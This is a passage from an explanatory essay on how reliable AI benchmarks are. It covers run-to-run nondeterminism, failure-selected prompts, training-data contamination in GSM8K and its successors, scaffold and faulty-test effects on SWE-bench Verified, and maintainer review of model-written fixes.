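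A low family pass^4 need not mean that answers change between runs. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs. For Astra, nearly all of the shortfall did. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, which implies that it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts every time and was almost always right on the rest. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, was erratic, with a pass@4 of 85.4% and a pass^4 of 60.9%.

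Taking a majority vote over several runs would help Luna on prompts that it usually gets right, but would do almost nothing for Astra. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, notes that agreement between runs is the sum of pass^k (the share of cases a model gets right every time) and the share in which it gives the same wrong answer every time, so a user who asks twice and gets the same answer may be seeing the same mistake.

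Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these prompts for lack of underlying capability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That conclusion relies heavily on family pass@4, on which a model can get a perfect score while being unable to do three out of four prompts. Astra's results are equally consistent with it being able to do most variants of a task but not a particular one. Different models also tend to fail the same variant. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on one prompt, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, while the other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers.

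A model that labelled the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to misread images, such as miscounted objects or misjudged positions. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were blocked responses rather than wrong answers. These occurred on 1.6% of its runs and lowered its score by 4.4 points.

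### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most prediction noise comes from the random choice of words. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on the text before it, including the tokens the model has already chosen. A different token early on can therefore change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines describes sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

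Answers change between runs because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

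The order of the additions changes between requests mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A common explanation is that the many processors on a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same numbers. When the company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

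These differences can affect scores as well as wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model using a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 9 points on the AIME 2024 maths problems and 1 point on the much larger MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, it fell to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied less, presumably because a swapped token has less later text to affect.

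Calculating in 32 bits makes swapped tokens rare, but different chips still add numbers in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order for the calculations that make up most of a model's work, and got identical results from these on three generations of Nvidia chips. The team also found that the standard template for one family of models inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight were using different prompts. This changed the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts, and the changes looked just like a hardware effect.

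Removing all this variation would make results easier to reproduce and debug, but it would not make the model more accurate. If the model gave the same answer on every run, pass^4 would equal pass@1, and details such as the exact wording could decide whether it was always right or always wrong on a borderline prompt. This is a good reason to test variants, and family pass^4 would be informative even for a model with no randomness.

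### Prompts chosen because models failed them

The exam's questions are simple, but they are not a sample of what people ask every day. The team started from AI mistakes that had spread on social media and wrote new prompts for which a failure would have "shock value". It kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Variants had to pass a similar filter that used two more models. News coverage nevertheless presented the exam as a test of ordinary use. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes its contents as "simple, everyday questions".

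Suppose, for example, that one in 50 ordinary easy questions would trip up the panel, and that a newer model gets 3% of those questions wrong and all the others right. It would get 3% of exam questions wrong, but only 0.06% of ordinary easy questions. The true ratio could be larger or smaller, and a newer model may also have weaknesses that the panel lacked and the exam therefore misses. Kelly and colleagues say that the exam is not "a uniform sample of everyday queries".

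*Humanity's Last Exam*, the very hard test whose name *Humanity's First Exam* plays on, used the same kind of filter. Its makers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). This is partly why models scored below 10% when the test was released in early 2025.

Filtering by failure also distorts comparisons between old and new models. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, has a family pass^4 of 51.7%, compared with Astra's 92.4%. Some of that gap is progress, but some of it exists because the team looked for prompts that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries got wrong. Comparisons among the newer models are safer, since 16 of the 18 came out after the team had finished writing.

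Filtering for questions that good models fail also selects faulty ones, because good models will "fail" a question if its prompt is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. After dropping seeds that too few people could solve, the team had 251 families, and its audit removed 115 of them for ambiguity, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or grading trouble. The audit seems to have worked well, because a later check by another model found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be right. But that figure covers all 18 models, while Astra's score depends on around ten failed families, and each one that turned out to be faulty would change the score by 0.7 points.

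The results still show that, on easy prompts chosen to expose weaknesses, models that are right on 96% to 98% of runs have an 8% to 20% chance of making at least one error when they must answer four variants four times each. These failures exist regardless of how the team found them, and a single-run average gives little hint of them. Anyone who wants the failure rate for their own use needs to draw prompts from that use, and will need many runs if failures must be very rare. A model that fails a prompt one time in 20 still has a 74% chance of answering it correctly six times in a row.

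The results also don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each seed prompt once, without a calculator or other tools. On the seeds that made it into the exam, they were right 90.8% of the time, even though the team had already removed the seeds that people found hardest. They did best on the visual prompts, where the models did worst. Nobody asked them to answer four variants four times each, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with Astra's 92.4%.

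## Grade-school maths tests and answers seen in training

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical problem, a man sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. For years, developers used the 1,319 test problems as a standard measure of mathematical reasoning, and by June 2024 the best models scored over 95%. By then the problems and their solutions had been public for three years. Because models learn largely from text collected from the web, a high score could come from working out the answers or from having seen them in training.

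### What leaked answers do to a score

Call the share of leaked items *f*, the model's success rate on them *q*, and the success rate it would have had on the same items if they had been new *p*. The leak then raises the score by

$$\text{bias} = f \times (q - p)$$

If a model with a true accuracy of 70% saw a fifth of the test items in training and gets 95% of those right, it scores 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%, which is five points too high. As with the leaked science questions earlier, adding items only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval stops including the true 70% at about 290 items, and with 10,000 items it runs from 74.2% to 75.8%.

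The bias also depends on which items leak. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data. If the model would have got 90% of the leaked fifth right anyway, the leak adds at most two points. Strong models also have little to gain. If a model would have got 93% of both the leaked and the unleaked items right anyway, a leak of a fifth of the items adds at most 1.4 points, which would be hard to detect from its score.

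### A newly written equivalent

One way to measure the bias is to write new problems of the same difficulty and compare scores on the old and new sets, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new test, GSM1k, without help from language models.

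To make GSM1k, each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The team dropped any problem on which a second person got a different answer, then dropped more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so if a model scores lower on GSM1k, harder problems are unlikely to be the reason.

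The team tested 63 models, all now old, and repeated the test with a second prompt that used different worked examples and a slightly different answer format. The table shows some of the results, in percentages and percentage points. A minus sign means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
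| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The two tests have different problems, so scores cannot be compared problem by problem. For a model that scores between 50% and 80%, the margin of error on the drop in score on GSM1k is three to four points either way. By the usual 5% threshold, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k with the first prompt and 12 with the second, when chance alone would produce one or two. Only five did so with both. This is strong evidence that some models had inflated scores, but the size of the drop for any one model is uncertain. DeepSeek-Math, for example, did three points better on the new problems with the first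 prompt and six points worse with the second.

Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on families of models than on single results. Scores for Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models tended to drop at almost every model size. With the second prompt, the average drop shrank from 3.8 points to 2.3 for the six Phi models and from 2.3 to 0.9 for the ten Mistral models. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by six points, but it still got half of GSM1k right.

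The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The formula above supports this explanation, but it also means the lack of a drop is only weak evidence that these models had not seen GSM8K.

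### Changed names and numbers

Later in 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, a team mostly from Apple, used a cheaper method in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. They tested 25 models. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the original problems to an average of 79.1% on the new versions, and Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

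The team also added a remark that sounded relevant but should not have affected the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% on these problems, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 85% on the originals to 18%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops in accuracy when names and numbers were changed. More broadly, they hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

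Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that most of the drops in score after the questions' names and numbers were changed could be due to chance. Each model's original score came from only 100 questions, so Gemma's 87% has a margin of error of more than six points either way. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Taken together, the results gave weak evidence of a drop.

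The new versions may also have been harder. In the one template that the Apple team printed in full, the original problem involved 62 toys, but the new versions used between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from tests of simple addition that arithmetic slips on the larger numbers would by themselves lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's score on that problem by about 4.5 points, while its overall score fell by 5.9 points.

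Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that most of the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a school maths problem gets every version of it right, so answers shouldn't be treated as weighted coin tosses. Their best evidence is that Gemma 2 9B solved some problems but got them wrong when only the names were changed. These failures show that the model was unreliable, but not that it had seen the originals in training, since the models in *Humanity's First Exam* also failed on particular variants of newly written prompts.

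A result that isn't significant with 100 questions doesn't rule out a real drop. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used a more sensitive analysis that compared each original problem with its own variants. Performance changed significantly for eight models. The variants contained larger numbers on average, and after allowing for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Just two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, showed changes for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

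The larger drops from irrelevant remarks were far too big to be chance, but a later replication gives a different reason to doubt them. For *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers generated 945 problems with added remarks, because Apple had not released its own. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these problems, and the drops closely matched those of 2024. Another model then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. For instance, a remark that a shop charged less for something last month could leave a reader unsure which price to use. On the 117 problems that passed, the drops were two points or less and indistinguishable from zero.

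That is too few problems to rule out a drop of a few points, and a second checking model passed 36% of the remarks instead of 12%. But the GPT-4o version tested was already current when the Apple paper came out, so model improvements since then can't explain its recovery. The original test probably measured, in part, how models handle ambiguous questions.

### How answers get into training data

The simplest way for a model to see test answers in training is for its training data to contain exact copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word. Olmo 3's developers had reported its ZebraLogic score, and have since fixed the error.

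Developers usually look for copies of test questions in training data by searching for overlapping text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 searched for shared runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 searched for shared strings of 50 characters. These methods need access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and they miss reworded copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after a developer removes every exact copy: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions of the problems, and synthetic data from other models.

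Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo's later-stage training data and 1% of the rest for semantic duplicates of test items. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, whatever its wording. For example, one item in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

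Some of this duplication is hard to avoid, since any large collection of code will include functions that flatten lists, but it still affects scores. When the team trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed in duplicates at about the rate they had found in Olmo's data, roughly four in 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts similar to MuSR items but not duplicates of them made almost no difference.

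Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so the models seem to have improved at MuSR's kind of question rather than at reasoning in general. The evidence for this is weaker because the benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance on it both before and after.

If that finding holds up, tests like GSM1k have a weakness. They compare a model's scores on old problems and new ones of the same kind, which shows whether it has memorised particular items. But heavy training on that kind of problem raises both scores, so a model whose score doesn't drop on the new problems could still be much worse at other maths.

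Another way to look for leaks is to measure the probability a model assigns to the test's text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B assigned the highest and lowest probabilities but had similar drops. Math-Shepherd assigned a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Its synthetic training data may have passed on the reasoning for GSM8K problems without the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned high probabilities and had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Having seen some of a test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score.

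Reworded tests such as GSM-Symbolic do not require access to the training data or the model's probabilities. But rewording can make a question ambiguous or change its difficulty, and a drop in score from either looks the same as one caused by memorisation.

### Tests that models cannot have seen

Maths competitions produce new problems every year, and *MathArena* (2025) tests models on them soon after they come out. It estimates that many models scored 10% to 20% too high on AIME 2024, an older competition. But new problems can resemble ones already online. *MathArena* found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though these were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results.

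Such tests also go out of date quickly, because a competition's problems are new only to models trained before it took place. *USA* (September 2026), a paper on training language agents, uses AIME 2025 and 33 problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

These small sets have little bias but a lot of chance error. A model that solves 24 of 30 problems has a 95% Wilson interval from about 63% to 90%. The contaminated 10,000-item test described above has a typical error of five points, nearly all of it bias. For a model with 70% accuracy, a fresh 30-item test has a typical error of 8.4 points, and a fresh test needs 84 items to be more accurate than the contaminated one. Pooling competitions is therefore worthwhile. *MathArena* combined 130 problems from four competitions, which was enough to distinguish most models.

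A private test can be larger and stay useful for longer, but someone has to run the models on it. To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that owned the models and trust those companies not to train on them. They kept a few problems back in case of a leak. They promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, which would let outsiders check its quality but end its use as a private test.

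In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way for outside evaluators to test a model without handing over their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the test together in a secure part of Google's cloud. Google can't see the questions, the evaluators can't see the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and cryptographic checks let each side verify this. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, on unreleased prompts.

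The announcement gives no scores, so the only result so far is that the procedure works. The procedure keeps questions from leaking during testing, which matters most for private tests that evaluators want to reuse on later models. It doesn't help when questions already resemble material on the web, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions.

### Rankings from a contaminated test

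A leak that affects every model equally does not change their order. If each model has seen the same fifth of the items and gets 95% of those right, a model with true accuracy *p* scores 0.8*p* + 19%. Every gap between scores shrinks by a fifth, so distinguishing two models takes about 1.6 times as many items.

Two models can be ranked in the wrong order if one saw more of the test answers in training than the other. The 70% model from the earlier example scores 75% because it has seen some answers, so it ranks above a better model that has seen none and scores 73%. A ranking of two models is reliable only if the gap between their scores is larger than any plausible difference between the biases in those scores.

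GSM1k shows roughly how large that difference can be. With the first prompt, each of the 63 models scored between 8.0 points lower and 3.8 points higher on the new problems than on the old ones. Any two models more than 12 points apart on GSM8K therefore kept their order on GSM1k, but closer pairs could swap. For example, Math-Shepherd was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7 points behind on GSM1k.

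GSM8K scores were thus good enough in 2024 to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between close competitors. On older tests, the leading models now usually score close together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found this on 29 of them. When leading models are a point or two apart, a small difference in what they saw in training can decide which comes first.

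## SWE-bench Verified and the effect of the test set-up

A program can score an answer to a school maths problem by checking a number, but tests of agents leave many more choices to the people who run them. The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports, mostly of software faults, that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved.

The model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix. The other set passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the model's changes don't break something else. A task counts as solved only if the model's version passes every test. In one task, a function in the maths library SymPy crashes on the formula 2x/(x − 1), and the hidden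 test checks that it returns the right expression.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people to a task. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68%, and chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the checkers thought an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the 500. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

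### One score and the choices behind it

*SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 69.0%, or 345 of 500 tasks. That score depends on at least six factors besides the model.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the group's set-up, explains why its prompt tells models to leave the existing tests alone. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function to tidy the code, and the hidden tests, which use the old name, would fail. Temperature can also matter a lot. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the small coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. For the larger Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to zero made no detectable difference.

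Vals AI used a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model issues a command, receives the output and issues the next command. Other scaffolds add special tools for searching and editing files, or make several attempts and pick one. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15.

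A model that reaches its token limit has to submit whatever it has. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens, plus 20 million for rereading earlier text, and has seen models hit these limits only when something goes wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time. Scores rose significantly, but the increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

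**Provider.** Epoch AI found that the choice of provider changed scores the most, although it measured this on GPQA-Diamond and tau-bench rather than on SWE-bench Verified. Many of the changes came from the cut-off responses and rejected requests described earlier, which an evaluator can find and rerun. Other faults are harder to spot, such as one host never receiving the setting for how much a model should reason, so that the model did equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". Such problems affected newer models more than established ones. A single provider may also offer more than one programming interface, and OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer one.

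**Test environment.** Each task runs in a small virtual computer with the right version of the project installed. The instructions for building it usually don't fix the version of every package, so Epoch AI warns that two copies built at different times may differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks need more computing resources, scores were 6 points higher with the most generous set-up than with the strictest.

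The test environment can also reveal the answer. A project's stored history contains the developers' fix, so Epoch AI deletes everything later than the report and cuts off internet access. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked these sources on the related SWE-bench Pro, two models' scores fell by 14 and 21 points.

SWE-bench Verified uses tests to score fixes, but the tests can reject correct fixes and accept incorrect ones. These errors turned out to be one of the benchmark's biggest problems.

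### Larger than the sampling error

A score of 69% on 500 independent tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. The scaffold's 11-point effect on GPT-5 is more than five times that standard error, and adding tasks would not shrink the effect.

Variation between runs is smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks. Each combination's score had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.8 points across runs. At the median of 1.5, a team needs about nine full runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and about 36 for a 1-point improvement. These figures apply only to the 500 tasks. All the tasks come from 12 projects, so even the 4-point margin is probably too narrow for a claim about other projects.

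Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. That is sensible, but matching set-ups isn't enough, because a 3-point lead on 500 tasks after one run each is typically only about 1.5 standard errors.

### A standard scaffold or the best one

There are two defensible ways to choose a scaffold. An evaluator who wants to compare models can give them all the same scaffold. Vals AI does this for most of its ranking, and the SWE-bench team does it in its official comparison of language models. The result supports a claim such as "with mini-SWE-agent, this model solves more of these tasks than that one". The claim should also include the version number, because the SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable.

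A shared scaffold may still favour some models, because developers train their models on some scaffolds more than others. The table gives scores for four models, each under two scaffolds. The first two rows are from Vals AI, and the other two are averages over ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Model | Simple scaffold | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.4% (Codex) |
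| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% (nano-agent) | 34.9% (R2E-Gym) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% (nano-agent) | 34.4% (R2E-Gym) |

DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it on R2E-Gym. With that scaffold it is level with Devstral-2, but with nano-agent it is 32 points behind. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the two models got the same tools, but they give very different ideas of how far apart the models are. Brand and Denain ran into a similar problem when some models often failed tasks because they couldn't call the tools the scaffold provided.

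The other choice is to look for the scaffold that gives each model its highest score. This suits questions about limits, such as whether a model could do something dangerous. OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track how well models can act on their own, and noted that GPT-4's score on an easier version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. A tester who had tried only the weakest scaffold would have concluded that GPT-4 could barely do this work. A high score with a good scaffold shows that the model can do at least that well with those tools, but not that it could do no better, because someone may later build a better scaffold.

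Finding the best scaffold takes trial and error. In the table, the simple scaffold beats both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, even though one would expect a developer's own coding product to get the most out of its model. However, I'd be careful with this comparison.

The product runs also cost a half to a third as much per task and finished much sooner, so the models may have done less work. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, models scored higher with the product. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with Codex, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% and 50.7%. Codex cut the gap between the two models from 12 points to 4.

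### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

Top scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know what caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

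In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task is to change the code checker Pylint, and its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. A working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked for things that the task description didn't include. For example, the developers of SymPy had fixed three problems together, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

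The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 from a smaller manual check. If nobody could solve these tasks honestly, the highest score anyone could reach honestly would be about 84%.

OpenAI also found that models' training data had included answers to some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. In some cases, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples of this but not the number of tasks affected.

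OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them. Scores have since risen far above 84%. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 topped the Vals AI ranking with 97.0%, which means it solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have memorized the fixes, but it may also have guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions, and some of the tasks may be less faulty than the engineers thought. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

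Some evidence suggests that memory doesn't account for all the progress. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed problems on which any of the compared models seemed to be reciting a fix. At the main threshold, this excluded 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Like other overlap filters, this one would miss cases where a model remembered only the idea behind a fix.

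OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. Scale AI released a checked set of 642 tasks in September 2026, according to the AI company Morph.

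### Passing the tests and being usable

A project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, may reject code that passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers to review model-written fixes for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted. They weren't told who or what had written each fix.

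The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic scores were still 24.2 points higher than the acceptance rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

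The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 fixes and has a margin of about 13 points either way. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points. METR's figures therefore understate the uncertainty in the gap's size, but there is little doubt that the gap exists.

Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. The choice of scorer also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5 passed the automatic tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

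The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. An earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had a similar result. On 18 larger tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points), but its code was often not usable as it stood.

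METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit. When METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the automatic tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks, which is little evidence that the tests reject good work. But the sample is small, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 18%, and the two groups studied different tasks and questions. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a working fix. METR asked whether maintainers would accept the particular fixes that models had produced, and a fix that fails an unfair test can still be bad for other reasons.

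### The model or the model with its set-up

The 69.0% is the score for GPT-5 working through mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's environment, as judged by these tests. Some conclusions about models alone are still safe. Command A has the lowest score in the same ranking, 7.8%, which is 89 points below Claude Opus 5, and no scaffold effect measured on this benchmark is close to that large.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 60.2% in the Vals AI ranking, 8.8 points behind GPT-5. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so GPT-5 is better at these tasks with mini-SWE-agent. But changing the scaffold moved the two models' scores by more than that, 11 and 15 points, so a different scaffold could plausibly put Kimi ahead. A company choosing between them would do better to test each model in the coding tool its programmers will use and have those programmers review the results.

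## METR's time horizons and the trend drawn through them

Scores on SWE-bench Verified and GSM8K aren't directly comparable because each benchmark has its own scale, and scores on either stop showing progress as models near 100%. METR avoids both problems by measuring models in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates, and the line through the points has become some of the best-known evidence on how fast AI is improving.

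People use the chart to make claims about what a particular model can do and how quickly models are improving. The evidence for the rate of improvement is much stronger than the evidence for any one model's horizon.

### From timed tasks to a trend

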